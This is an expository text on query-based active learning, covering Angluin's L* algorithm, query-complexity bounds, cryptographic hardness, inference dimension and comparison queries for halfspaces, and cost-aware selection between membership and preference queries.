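A finite automaton moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a string, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the L* algorithm, which identifies such an automaton from membership and equivalence queries.

L* has to discover the states without seeing them. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains that the method relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which says that two strings lead to the same state of the smallest possible automaton if and only if no ending, added to both, makes one acceptable and the other unacceptable. The learner can therefore tell states apart by trying different endings.

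It records the results in an observation table. The rows are a set S of strings, together with each of those strings followed by one more symbol. The columns are a set E of endings. The entry for row s and column e records whether the target contains s followed by e. *Learning Automata* (2024) sets out the original algorithm, which runs as follows:

1. Put only the empty string, written ε, in S and E. Fill in the table with membership queries.
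2. Check that the table is closed: the row of every one-symbol extension must match the row of some string in S. If one does not, add that extension to S.
3. Check that the table is consistent: if two strings in S have the same row, they must still have matching rows after any one symbol is added to both. If adding the symbol a makes them differ in column e, add the ending ae to E.
4. When the table passes both checks, build a hypothesis with one state for each distinct row in S. The row of ε is the start state, and a state is accepting if its entry in column ε is "yes". From the row of s, the symbol a leads to the row of sa.
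5. Ask an equivalence query. If the answer is "yes", stop. Otherwise add the counterexample and all its prefixes to S, and go back to step 2.

The closed check ensures that every transition has a state to go to, and the consistent check ensures that it has only one.

Suppose the shop is across a river from the depot. A route is a string in which a means "drive one block" and b means "cross the river". The target is the set of routes that end on the shop's side, which are the strings with an odd number of b's. The smallest automaton that recognizes this set has two states, one for each bank.

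The learner asks about ε (no), a (no) and b (yes). The table is not closed, because the row of b is "yes" and the only string in S has the row "no". The learner adds b to S and asks about its extensions, ba (yes) and bb (no). The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two strings in S have different rows. The hypothesis has two states, where a leaves the state unchanged and b switches it. The teacher says "yes" to the first equivalence query, after five membership queries.

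A two-state target never requires a counterexample, because column ε already separates the accepting state from the other. A three-state target can require the other steps. Suppose a sightseer accepts any route that crosses the river at least twice. The answers for ε, a and b are all "no", so the first hypothesis has one state and accepts nothing. The teacher returns the counterexample bb, and the learner adds b and bb to S.

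The table is now inconsistent. The strings ε and b have the same row, "no", but adding b to each gives b (no) and bb (yes). The learner adds the column b, which produces this table:

| String | Followed by ε | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|
| ε (in S) | No | No |
| b (in S) | No | Yes |
| bb (in S) | Yes | Yes |
| a | No | No |
| ba | No | Yes |
| bba | Yes | Yes |
| bbb | Yes | Yes |

The three strings in S have three different rows, which stand for no crossings so far, one crossing, and two or more. The second hypothesis is correct. The learner has asked two equivalence queries and ten membership queries. It did not need a membership query for bb because the counterexample already gave that string's label.

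### How many queries L* needs

Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the target and m the length of the longest counterexample. Each wrong hypothesis leads to at least one new distinct row, and there can't be more distinct rows than states, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries. The set S has at most n + m(n − 1) strings, because each counterexample adds up to m prefixes, and E has at most n endings. For an alphabet of fixed size, the number of membership queries therefore grows at most in proportion to mn². Chase and Freitag (2019) quote the same figures in *Bounds in Query Learning*.

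Later versions make better use of long counterexamples. The version in the Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* adds only one string and one ending for each counterexample. The learner replaces a prefix of the counterexample with the string that represents the state the hypothesis reaches after that prefix, then makes a membership query on the result. The answer matches the counterexample's true label when the prefix is empty but not when it is the whole string, so binary search can find a point where the answer changes. That point reveals a new state and an ending that separates it from an old one.

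This takes about log₂ m membership queries per counterexample, plus at most n²(1 + k) to fill in the table, where k is the number of symbols in the alphabet. With 100 states, a two-symbol alphabet and counterexamples 1,000 symbols long, the bound falls from about 30 million membership queries to about 31,000. A counterexample can also be useful more than once. In the notes' example, a four-state automaton that counts b's, the teacher returns bbb twice and the learner finds a new state each time.

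According to *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023), a learner that knows the number of states can identify the target from membership queries alone, but may need exponentially many. The reason is again combination locks, which are automata with n + 2 states that accept exactly one binary string of length n. L* handles a lock easily because its first proposal accepts nothing, so the teacher has to reply with the combination.

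If random tests replace the equivalence query, they will probably never hit the combination of a long lock, and the learner will stop with an automaton that rejects everything. PAC identification counts this as a success if the combination rarely comes up, even though the automaton doesn't reveal the combination. Angluin shows that the number of random examples needed for PAC identification of a single string of length n grows only in proportion to n.

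### Bounds for any class with both kinds of query

Chase and Freitag use two quantities to estimate how many membership and equivalence queries a class needs in total. One is the Littlestone dimension, d, which is the largest number of membership queries a learner can ask, choosing each based on the earlier answers, such that every possible sequence of answers fits some concept in the class. d is at most log₂ N.

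The consistency dimension, c, depends on which sets the learner may propose. It is the smallest number such that, for every set the learner may not propose, there are c items where no concept in the class agrees with that set on all of them.

The learner needs at most

d × max(1, c − 1) + 1

queries, including a final equivalence query that confirms the target. For the nine length-based sets, d = 3 and c = 2, so four queries are enough. If the person accepts exactly one of eight routes and the robot may propose only single routes, d is 1. But c is 8, because seven "no" labels still fit the eighth route. The bound is then eight: seven queries to eliminate the other routes and one to confirm the answer. If the robot may also propose the empty set, c falls to 2 and the bound to two queries.

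An earlier bound was c log₂ N, rounded up. Replacing log₂ N with d matters most when a class is large but has a simple structure, as in the single-route example. The number of queries needed is at least c and grows at least in proportion to d. A family of classes is therefore learnable with polynomially many queries if and only if both dimensions grow polynomially.

For automata with at most n states, Chase and Freitag use the Myhill–Nerode theorem to bound c. If a set of strings needs more than n states, there are n + 1 strings such that, for any two of them, adding some ending to both puts one in the set and the other outside it. Labelling both extended strings for every pair takes n(n + 1) labels and proves that no n-state automaton fits, so c is at most n(n + 1). Since d is at most of order n log n, the total number of queries is at most of order n³ log n. Unlike the bounds for L*, this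 one doesn't depend on the length of the counterexamples. *Query Learning of Advice and Nominal Automata* (2024) extends the approach to nominal automata, which can read symbols from an infinite alphabet.

These results cover the number of questions but not the computation needed to choose them. Chase and Freitag's learner has to compare the Littlestone dimensions of the classes that each possible answer would leave, so choosing even a few questions can take an impractical amount of computation.

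### When computing time is the limit

Encryption shows the difference between the two limits most clearly. Suppose the target is the set of encrypted messages that decrypt to 1 under a secret 2,048-bit key. There are at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible keys, so a majority-vote learner would need only about 2,048 equivalence queries, but it would be difficult to work out what to propose in each one.

In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov (1991) use this to prove that some classes are hard to learn. Their learner can ask membership queries and draw random labelled examples, then must predict the label of one new random item with a small chance of error. This task is easier than exact identification, because any class that is learnable in polynomial time from membership and equivalence queries is also predictable in this sense. A class that is hard to predict is therefore also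 hard to identify.

The proof turns a successful learner into a code-breaker. The code-breaker is allowed to have messages decrypted before receiving the one it must crack, and it runs the learner as follows:

- When the learner asks a membership query, the code-breaker has that message decrypted and passes on the answer.
- When the learner wants a random example, the code-breaker encrypts a random bit with the public key.
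- When the learner is ready to predict, the code-breaker gives it the message to crack.

A learner that predicts correctly three times in four would let the code-breaker guess the hidden bit much more accurately than chance. If the encryption is secure against this attack, no such learner can run in polynomial time. The argument applies to every class that can express decryption compactly. Angluin and Kharitonov's results depend on at least one of three problems being intractable: inverting RSA encryption, factoring certain large numbers called Blum integers, or recognising squares in modular arithmetic.

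Small changes to a class can decide whether membership queries help:

| Class | Polynomial-time prediction without membership queries | With membership queries |
|---|---|---|
| One finite automaton | No, under cryptographic assumptions | Yes |
| Unions or intersections of several automata | No, under cryptographic assumptions | No, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Boolean formulas that use each variable once | No, under cryptographic assumptions | Yes |
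| Boolean formulas that use each variable up to three times | No, under cryptographic assumptions | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

Angluin and Kharitonov assume that some functions are easy to compute but too hard for any polynomial-sized circuit to invert. Under this assumption, they prove that general DNF formulas, which allow negation, are either predictable in polynomial time without membership queries, at least when the formulas and distributions are not too complex, or unpredictable even with membership queries.

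In this argument, each item has a digital signature. A modified formula accepts an item only if the original formula accepts it and the signature is valid. The random examples arrive signed, but the learner can't sign new items. If it asks about an item it has not seen, the answer is "no" unless it has forged a signature. It can therefore predict the answers to its membership queries and gains nothing by asking them.

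The learner also loses much of the benefit of membership queries if it may ask only about certain items. L* relies on asking about any string, including ones that never occur in practice. Angluin and Kharitonov show that, under the same kind of assumptions, even a single automaton can become hard to predict when the learner may use only a restricted set of strings. A robot that can ask only about routes on the current map may face the same difficulty.

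## Estimating how much preference queries save

A ranking reduces the number of membership queries, but producing it takes comparisons. Sorting eight routes two at a time can take 16 comparisons, while asking about each route directly takes eight membership queries. Sorting n items takes about n log₂ n comparisons, so a learner that had to sort everything first would do better to ask for all n labels. Comparisons reduce the total number of queries only if answers about a few items determine the labels of many others.

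For that, the learner needs to know something about how the items relate to each other. Kane and colleagues treat each item as a point with d numerical features. The person gives each item x a score f(x), a weighted sum of its features plus a constant, and accepts the item if f(x) ≥ 0. In a preference query, the learner asks whether f(x₁) ≥ f(x₂). With two features, the accepted points form a half-plane, the region on one side of a straight line. With three features, the boundary is a plane and the accepted region is called a half-space, a term also used in higher dimensions.

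Suppose the person scores each route as 12 − length in kilometres − 2 × number of busy junctions. The robot's map shows both features of every route, but the robot does not know the formula.

### Why labels alone can take n questions

*Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) repeats an argument that Dasgupta made in 2004. If n points lie on a circle, some line separates any one of them from all the others, so the person might accept that point and nothing else. As with the combination lock, after n − 1 answers of "no" the learner still can't label the last point. The argument works even if all the points sit on a short arc, so knowing roughly which way the boundary faces does not help.

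Comparisons help a great deal here because the score rises to a single peak and then falls to a single trough around the circle. The learner can find both with about log n comparisons, using a search much like binary search. If the person refuses the peak, they refuse every point. If they accept the peak and refuse the trough, a binary search down each side finds where the accepted points end.

### The half-plane algorithm

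Kane and colleagues give an algorithm for points in any arrangement on the plane:

1. Choose 30 unlabelled points at random.
2. Ask for the label of each one.
3. Use comparisons to find q, the lowest-scoring accepted point in the sample, and v, the highest-scoring refused point. These are the sample points nearest the boundary on each side.
4. Draw the convex hull of the accepted points, which is the shape a rubber band would make around them. Two of its edges meet at q. Extend them to form a cone with its tip at q. Do the same for the refused points, with the tip at v.
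5. Label every point in the first cone "yes" and every point in the second cone "no".
6. Repeat with the points that still have no label.

Each round takes 30 membership queries and at most 30 comparisons.

To see why the cones are safe, suppose q is a route of 4 km with three junctions. Its neighbours on the hull are p, with 5 km and two junctions, and r, with 3 km and three junctions. We know from the comparisons that p and r both score at least as high as q. So adding a kilometre while removing a junction does not lower the score, and neither does removing a kilometre alone. Because the score is a weighted sum, this is true for any route.

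Now take a route of 6 km with no junctions. The robot can reach it from q by making the first change three times and the second change once, so it scores at least as high as q and the person must accept it. In general, for any α and β that are not negative,

f(q + α(p − q) + β(r − q)) = f(q) + α(f(p) − f(q)) + β(f(r) − f(q)) ≥ f(q) ≥ 0.

The three labels alone would not have been enough, because someone who refuses every route over 5.5 km would also accept q, p and r. But if that person scored routes by length, they would rank p below q, which the comparison rules out.

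To estimate how many points a round labels, suppose we draw 31 points at random and build the cones from all of them. At most six points determine the cones: the two tips and each tip's two neighbours. Leaving out any one of the other points does not change the cones, which still contain it. So for at least 25 of the 31 points, the answers about the other 30 give the label. Because the draw was random, a point outside a sample of 30 has at least a 25 in 31 chance, about 81%, of getting its label from that sample.

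With a million points, seven rounds use at most 420 queries and leave, on average, no more than about ten points unlabelled. Without preference queries, labelling every point could take a million queries. The expected number of rounds grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points.

The learner doesn't need to store the whole pool either. In *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021) build a wider cone from every direction in which a comparison has shown the score to rise, not only the two edges at q. They prove that five points on each side of the boundary are enough to preserve every label the learner could infer from that side's sample. The learner can therefore take points from a stream, keep a fixed number and discard the rest.

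### Inference dimension

The algorithm works because in any large enough sample, some labels follow from answers about the other points. Kane and colleagues generalize this by defining the inference dimension of a class as the smallest k such that, for any k items and any target, the label of at least one item follows from the answers about the others.

For routes that the person judges by length alone, k is 3, and no comparisons are necessary. Among any three routes, two have the same label. If the person accepts both, the "yes" for the longer one implies a "yes" for the shorter. If the person refuses both, the "no" for the shorter one implies a "no" for the longer. Two routes are not enough, because if the person accepts route 5 and refuses route 6, neither answer implies the other.

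For half-planes, k is at most 7. Any seven points include four with the same label. If the person accepts all four, draw arrows from the lowest-scoring one to the other three. The score does not fall along any arrow, so all three point into the same half of the plane, and one lies between the other two. The point at its tip is in the cone that the other points form, so its label follows from the answers about them. The same reasoning works for four refused points. Kane and colleagues note that the exact value is 5.

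Without comparisons, the inference dimension of half-planes is infinite, because of the points on a circle. For label queries alone, the inference dimension is essentially the star number, which Hanneke and Yang introduced in 2015. Wang and Dughmi (2026) define the star number in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* as the largest number of points for which the class has one central concept and, for each point, another concept that disagrees with the central one on that point and agrees with it on the rest.

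The inference dimension gives bounds in both directions:

- If it is k, a learner can label any n items with O(k log k log n) queries in expectation.
- Some set of k items takes a number of queries at least proportional to k.

For the upper bound, the learner samples 4k items in each round, asks for their labels and sorts them by score, which takes about 4k + 4k log₂ 4k queries. It then labels everything that follows from the answers. As with the 31 points, in any 4k + 1 items the learner can keep setting aside an item whose label follows from the rest until fewer than k remain, so more than three-quarters of the labels follow from the others. A random new item therefore has at least a 3/4 chance of getting its label from the sample. So at least half the time, a round labels at least half of the remaining items, and the expected number of rounds is at most 2 log₂ n.

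For half-planes with k = 5, this comes to about 4,200 queries for a million points, but about 2,100 for 1,000 points, where asking for every label would take fewer. The formula is only an upper bound, and the cone algorithm avoids most of the sorting, but the saving still depends on a large pool.

The lower bound relies on each query involving at most two items. If the inference dimension is greater than k, there are k items and a target for which no item's label can be inferred from the answers to queries about the others. A learner that makes fewer than k/2 queries never asks about at least one of these items, so it cannot know that item's label.

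The number of queries grows with log n if the inference dimension is finite. If it is infinite, then for every n some pool of n items takes at least n/2 queries. The same split appears under PAC identification, where a learner that tolerates error ε needs a pool whose size is roughly proportional to 1/ε. The number of queries then grows with log(1/ε) if the inference dimension is finite, and at least in proportion to 1/ε in the worst case if it is infinite. If a stricter ε raises the pool from 1,000 items to 100,000, the finite-dimension bound rises by only two-thirds.

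These totals count a comparison and a label as one question each. Xu and colleagues count them separately in their work on noise-tolerant learning. They try to use as few labels as possible, and may use more than 1/ε comparisons to do it. That makes sense if comparisons are much easier to get than labels, but it does not reduce the total number of questions to log(1/ε).

### Three features are enough to lose the saving

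With three features, the inference dimension is infinite even with comparisons. Kane and colleagues prove this by representing the concepts described earlier as half-spaces in three dimensions. Those concepts all order the items identically by distance from the boundary.

A small version has five items, A to E, numbered j = 1 to 5. The features of item j are 10ʲ, j × 10ʲ and j² × 10ʲ. For any whole number i, the score 10ʲ × (2(j − i)² − 1) is a weighted sum of these features. It is negative only when j = i, so each choice of i from 1 to 5 gives a person who refuses only item i. Setting i = 0 gives a person who accepts them all.

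| Item | Score if the person accepts all five | Score if they refuse only C | Score if they refuse only D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70 | 170 |
| B | 700 | 100 | 700 |
| C | 17,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| D | 310,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| E | 4,900,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |

All three people prefer the later letter in any comparison that doesn't involve the item they refuse, because the powers of ten outweigh everything else. To find out whether a person refuses a particular item, the learner has to ask a question that involves it. Each question compares two items, so with n items the learner needs at least n/2 questions.

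This is a severe limit, since many decisions depend on at least three things. However, the example needs very unusual items. With 1,000 items, the features would have about 1,000 digits, which is more precise than any map's description of a route.

### Short descriptions and clear margins

Kane and colleagues prove that comparisons again have an advantage when the features have short descriptions. If each item takes B bits to write down, the learner needs about B log n queries, ignoring smaller factors.

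The proof starts with m accepted points, x₁ to xₘ, in order of score, so the step from each point to the next, xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ, never lowers the score. There are 2ᵐ⁻¹ subsets of these steps, and each subset has a sum. If each of the d features is a whole number from 0 to N, there are at most (2mN + 1)ᵈ possible sums. Once m is large enough, there are more subsets than possible sums, so two different subsets must have the same sum.

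Suppose that steps 1 and 4 add up to the same move as steps 2 and 3. Going from the first point to the fifth takes all four steps, which is the same as taking steps 2 and 3 twice each. Those two steps involve only the second, third and fourth points, so the learner can tell, without asking about the fifth point, that it scores at least as high as the first and must be acceptable. The general proof applies the same reasoning to the last step on which the two choices differ.

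With three features that take whole-number values up to 1,000, this argument gives an inference dimension of at most 102. The general upper bound is then about 157,000 queries for a million items, which is far more than for half-planes but less than a sixth of the million labels.

The second condition is a margin, meaning that no item lies too close to the boundary. Let η be the smallest absolute score in the pool divided by the largest. The number of queries is then at most about d log(1/η) log n, again omitting smaller factors. Because η appears inside a logarithm, even a tiny margin helps. But in the table of five items, the smallest score is a tiny fraction of the largest, and each further item makes the ratio roughly ten times smaller. log(1/η) therefore grows in proportion to n, so the bound doesn't guarantee any saving over querying every item.

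Even with a wide margin, preference queries may save little if the number of features can grow with the number of items. Suppose each route passes through a district that no other route visits, and the person might object to any of the districts. Answers about other routes then give no information about a given route. Kane and colleagues construct n items of this kind with n + 1 features and a margin of at least 1/8, where each item is at distance 1 from the origin. Labelling them all still takes a number of queries proportional to n.

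### Scoring N yes-or-no features

The saving is easy to see for items with yes-or-no features, because their descriptions are very short. Suppose a route has N of these features, such as lit, paved, flat and quiet. The person adds or subtracts points for each feature and accepts the route if the total reaches a threshold. There are 2ᴺ combinations of features to label.

Learning from membership queries alone can take exponentially many questions, because the person might accept only one combination of features. For example, suppose a route gains one point each for being lit and paved, loses one point each for being flat and quiet, and needs two points to be accepted. The person then accepts only routes that are lit and paved but neither flat nor quiet. Every combination has a scoring rule that accepts it alone, so Angluin's lower bound for single strings applies.

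With 20 features, a robot can find the acceptable combination in 20 preference queries, while membership queries alone can take over a million. The robot asks which of two routes that differ only in lighting is preferred, and the answer shows whether lighting raises or lowers the score. Repeating this for each feature identifies the highest-scoring combination, which must be the acceptable one.

When the person may accept many combinations, the robot also has to learn how the features trade off against each other. Kane and colleagues show that O(N² log² N) queries are enough in expectation to label all 2ᴺ combinations, and a more efficient sorting method reduces this to O(N² log N). The information bound implies that no set of yes-or-no questions could do much better, because the number of different threshold rules is about 2 to a power proportional to N². For N = 20, N² is 400 and N² log₂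 N is about 1,700, ignoring constant factors.

The learner asks few questions but may need a lot of computation. The obvious method checks after each round which of the 2ᴺ combinations now have a known label. Kane and colleagues left open whether a learner can ask this few questions and still run in time polynomial in N.

### Typical data instead of the worst case

The three-dimensional example depends on an extreme set of points. In *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020) study points drawn from a reasonable distribution. They define the average inference dimension as a function g(n) that bounds, for every target, the chance that a random sample of n points contains no point whose label follows from the rest.

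Their main result needs two conditions, possibly after stretching, rotating or shifting the data:

- Points far from the centre are rare: the chance that a point lies more than dα from the origin is at most c₁/α.
- Points do not pile up on a flat surface: the chance that a point lies within α of any given boundary is at most c₂α.

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and the conditions hold for every α > 0. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex shapes meet the conditions, as do some distributions with much heavier tails. The second condition rules out features with only a few possible values, such as "lit" or "not lit", because many items would then lie on the same plane.

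Under these conditions, g(n) is at most 2^(−Ω(n²/(d log d))) once n is large enough compared with d. The proof discards the third of the sample nearest the boundary and the third furthest from it. With very high probability, the smallest and largest scores in the middle third are close enough for the margin result to apply, so at least one label in that third follows from the others.

Hopkins, Kane and Lovett then compare four ways of learning when the points are drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. In the middle column, the learner may mislabel a fraction ε of the points. In the right-hand column, it must never mislabel a point but may answer "I don't know" on a fraction ε of them. The table omits constants that may depend on d and, except in the last row, logarithmic factors.

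| What the learner gets | Some errors allowed | No errors, but may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of random points | d/ε | (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) |
| Labels of points it chooses | At least (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) | At least (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) |
| Labels and comparisons of random points | At least 1/ε | At most d/ε |
| Labels and comparisons of points it chooses | d log(1/ε) | At most d log²(1/ε) |

When some errors are allowed, the learner needs both comparisons and the ability to choose its questions to get the large saving. Comparing random points is not enough because two parallel boundaries give the same ranking of all points. If one cuts off a small sliver of the ball and the other cuts off nothing, the learner can't distinguish them until a random point lands in the sliver.

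The saving depends heavily on the dimension d. In two dimensions with ε = 0.0001, the formula for chosen labels gives about 22 and the formula with comparisons gives about 27, so constant factors would decide which is better. In ten dimensions, the figures are about 1,900 and 130. The gap becomes large in fewer dimensions if the learner must never be wrong. In three dimensions, labels alone then give 10,000 and comparisons give about 530.

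When errors are allowed, Hopkins, Kane and Lovett's learner uses comparisons to find which way the boundary faces, then membership queries and binary search to find where it lies, so it never has to sort the whole pool. Comparisons can find the direction because subtracting one score from another removes the constant in f, which makes comparing x with y the same as asking for the label of x − y under a parallel boundary through the origin. Balcan and Long showed in 2013 that labels alone are enough to learn boundaries through the origin efficiently if the data come from a log-concave distribution (a family that includes the normal).

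They also simulated the version that makes no errors, averaging 500 trials for each setting. On samples of up to 1,024 points from a three-dimensional ball, the number of queries grew roughly logarithmically with sample size when the learner could use comparisons, and far faster when it could not. The boundary in these trials only touched the ball, which is a hard case for labels. A program answered every query correctly. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends the approach to noisy answers.

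### Other ways to get the same saving

Labels alone can also overcome the difficulty with the points on the circle if the robot knows that the person uses one of D possible weightings of the features. Each weighting ranks all the routes, so the robot could run a binary search on each ranking, which takes about D log n queries. Black and colleagues reduce this to the order of D + log n, which is the best possible. Their learner runs the searches together, so that every few queries rule out either one weighting or a fixed share of the points. If the person judges by one of d features and the robot does not know which, the number of queries grows with d + log n.

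Suppose the person accepts deliveries that are neither too early nor too late. Finding the acceptable window from labels alone can take n questions, because it might contain only one of the n possible times. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) lets the learner also ask whether the score is rising or falling at a given time. Asking "Would slightly later be better?" is close to comparing two neighbouring times, and it lets the learner find the best time by binary search.

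More generally, when the score is a polynomial of degree d in one feature, a learner that can ask for the sign of the score and of each of its derivatives up to order d − 1 needs only O(d³ log n) queries. If even one of those derivatives is unavailable, the learner needs on the order of n queries in the worst case. With two features and a polynomial of degree two, such questions do not help in the worst case. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also described an open problem, which is to find a simple set of questions for half-spaces in three dimensions.

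Membership queries become much more powerful if the learner can invent items. Wang and Dughmi point out that the learner can then learn half-planes from about log(1/ε) labels alone, because it can ask about any point on the plane and narrow down the line's position. For half-spaces in d dimensions, Black and colleagues cite a method that needs only about d log n such queries, ignoring smaller factors, even where comparisons between existing items fail. Inventing items does not help with every class. An interval on a line can be arbitrarily short, so finding it still takes on the order of 1/ε queries.

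An invented item may make no sense to the person answering. For example, the robot might need to ask about a route with 2.6 junctions. Kane and colleagues prefer comparisons between existing items, partly because of 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum in which learning from arbitrary invented examples worked poorly with a human teacher.

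## Choosing the next question when both kinds are available

The totals so far count a preference query and a membership query as one question each. If people find one kind easier to answer, the learner should add up effort instead. If a membership query takes effort a and a preference query takes effort b, then one membership query takes as much effort as a/b preference queries.

### When comparisons pay for themselves

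The robot has at least four ways to find the acceptable routes among the eight:

- **Ask about every route.** This takes eight membership queries. It works for any of the 256 subsets and assumes nothing about preferences.
- **Sort, then search.** The robot ranks all the routes with up to 16 comparisons and finds the cut-off with up to four membership queries.
- **Sort around pivots.** The robot picks one route, the pivot, compares every other route with it, and asks whether the pivot is acceptable. A "yes" settles every better route and a "no" settles every worse one. It then repeats this with the undecided routes. If each pivot splits them as evenly as possible, the robot makes at most 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 comparisons and four membership queries.
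- **Use one pivot, then ask.** After the first round at most four routes remain, and the robot asks about each. This takes seven comparisons and at most five membership queries.

The last three plans all need the person's preferences to respect membership. Sorting first replaces four membership queries with 16 comparisons, so it beats asking about every route when 4a > 16b, or a > 4b. The same calculation gives the other break-even points:

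| Plan | Cost | If a = 2b | If a = 3b | If a = 8b | Beats eight membership queries when a/b is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every route | 8a | 16b | 24b | 64b | – |
| Sort, then search | 4a + 16b | 24b | 28b | 48b | 4 |
| Sort around pivots | 4a + 11b | 19b | 23b | 43b | 2.75 |
| One pivot, then ask | 5a + 7b | 17b | 22b | 47b | 2.33 |

Of these four plans, asking about every route takes the least effort up to a ratio of 2.33, using one pivot takes the least from 2.33 to 4, and using pivots throughout takes the least above 4.

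Pivots rarely split the routes so evenly. If the robot picks pivots at random and the target is routes 1 to 5, it makes about 14.6 comparisons and 4.1 membership queries on average, which raises the break-even ratio from 2.75 to about 3.8. It can also do worse than any other plan. If the person accepts every route and each pivot happens to be the best one left, the robot makes all 28 comparisons and all eight membership queries.

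The difference between sorting and using pivots grows with the number of routes. For 1,000 routes, pivots that split the routes evenly require 1,984 comparisons and 10 membership queries, so they are worthwhile once a membership query takes slightly more than twice the effort of a comparison. A full sort requires nearly 9,000 comparisons and is worthwhile only if a membership query takes more than about nine times the effort. Most of the extra comparisons are between two clearly acceptable routes or two clearly unacceptable ones.

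That waste is much worse when answers are noisy, because the learner must repeat a comparison many times to separate two nearly equal items. In one of Xu and colleagues' thresholding simulations, ranking just 20 items took hundreds of millions of comparisons. Their own method, Rank-Search, compares each undecided item with random rivals until it has a rough ranking, then runs a binary search on that ranking with direct labels. It settles the items that are clearly above or below the boundary and ranks the rest more precisely in the next round.

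In Xu and colleagues' examples, where few of the K items lie near the threshold, Rank-Search needs on the order of log² K labels, while any method using only labels needs at least on the order of K. The saving was smaller on a collection of reading passages, possibly because many of them were close to the threshold. Xu and colleagues report labels and comparisons separately because they had no set cost ratio for combining them.

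### A greedy rule with prices

When each question has a known cost, a simple approach is to ask the one that removes the most candidates per unit cost. *Average-Case Active Learning with Costs* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2009) defines a question's shrinkage as the share of the version space, weighted by probability, that it removes on average. At each step, the learner picks the question with the highest ratio of shrinkage to cost.

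Suppose the robot has ranked the eight routes and considers the nine cut-offs equally likely. Asking about route 4 splits the cut-offs into groups of four and five, for a shrinkage of 1 − (4/9)² − (5/9)², or about 0.49. Asking about route 1 splits them into groups of one and eight, for a shrinkage of about 0.20. If both questions took the same effort, the robot would ask about route 4. But if judging route 4 takes three times the effort of judging route 1, the ratios of shrinkage to effort are 0.16 for route 4 and 0.20 for route 1, so the robot asks about route 1 first.

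Guillory and Bilmes prove that this rule's expected cost is at most 12 ln(1/p) times the lowest possible, where p is the probability of the least likely concept. This guarantee holds for any query costs, but it is loose. For nine equally likely cut-offs, the factor is about 26.

The proof assumes that each concept is consistent with only one answer to each question, which is true of membership queries but generally not of comparisons. The learner therefore can't calculate how much a comparison will narrow the set of possible concepts on average unless it has some idea of how the person ranks the items.

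### How Shah and colleagues choose

Shah and colleagues designed an algorithm for this situation, in a paper first presented in 2023 and published in 2025. The learner asks questions of either kind until at most one concept is left in the version space. It tries to keep down the total cost

a × (number of membership queries) + b × (number of preference queries).

No fixed plan is best for every teacher, since comparisons help a great deal if the teacher can rank every pair and not at all if the teacher always answers "incomparable". Planning the whole sequence of questions is also impractical. There are only 36 possible first questions about eight routes, but there are about 2.1 million about strings of up to ten symbols from a two-letter alphabet.

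The learner therefore narrows the choice to one question of each kind:

1. It selects a few concepts that it has not yet ruled out. The implementation uses two.
2. It finds a small set of items, at most two per concept, that includes an item on which the selected concepts differ.
3. From these items, it picks the membership query and the comparison that leave the fewest selected concepts in the worst case.

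Once two concepts are selected, the membership query is certain to eliminate one of them, but the preference query may eliminate neither, for instance if one concept contains the other.

The learner then has to choose between the two questions. It scores each by a loss, where lower is better:

loss = (c / max(a, b)) × (candidates left / candidates before).

Here c is a for a membership query and b for a preference query. With a = 8 and b = 1, a membership query that leaves half the candidates has a loss of 0.5, while a preference query that leaves three-quarters of them has a loss of 1/8 × 3/4, or about 0.09. The learner estimates the candidate counts by sampling.

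Two rules, which Shah and colleagues call experts, use this loss to recommend a question. The pessimistic expert uses the loss from the worst answer the teacher could give to each question, leaving out "incomparable". The historical expert uses the average loss that each kind of question has produced so far. Each expert converts its two losses into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the question with the lower loss a higher probability but never rules out the other. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the probabilities favour the lower loss more strongly. If the membership query has a loss of 0.5 and the comparison has a loss of 0.09, the comparison gets a probability of about 60% at a temperature of 1 and about 98% at 0.1.

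The learner picks an expert at random, weighted by past performance, and then picks a question according to that expert's probabilities. After receiving the answer, it calculates the actual loss and updates the experts' weights using EXP4, a standard algorithm for bandit problems, in which a learner sees only the result of the option it chose.

*Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for updating the experts' weights. For each expert, the learner divides the probability that the expert gave to the chosen question by the overall probability of choosing that question, and multiplies the result by the loss. The expert's weight is proportional to exp(−ηS), where S is the sum of these amounts and η is a learning rate.

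Suppose the two experts have equal weight. The pessimistic expert gives the comparison a probability of 0.8 and the historical expert gives it 0.4, so the overall probability is 0.6. The learner asks for the comparison, receives the answer "incomparable", and incurs a loss of 0.125. The loss assigned to the pessimistic expert is 0.8/0.6 × 0.125 ≈ 0.17, and the loss assigned to the historical expert is about 0.08. With η = 1, the historical expert's weight rises from 50% to about 52%.

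EXP4 limits how much the learner's expected total loss can exceed the loss from following the better expert throughout. Eldowa and colleagues give this limit as √(2TK ln N) for T rounds, K options and N experts. With two kinds of question and two experts, the limit is about 7.4 over 20 questions, or 0.37 per question, where the highest possible loss per question is 1. It falls to 0.05 per question after about 1,100 questions. A person teaching a robot would probably answer far fewer, so the guarantee means little in practice.

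Shah and colleagues also prove that, if the target is in the class, the algorithm identifies it after finitely many questions with probability 1. Softmax always leaves some chance of asking a membership query that separates two remaining concepts. Each such query removes at least one concept, so if that chance is at least p in every round, the learner needs at most (N − 1)/p rounds on average for a class of N concepts. The result doesn't guarantee that the learner finishes quickly, since the bound is 2,550 rounds for 256 concepts and p = 0.1.

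### Turning a preference into a constraint on an automaton

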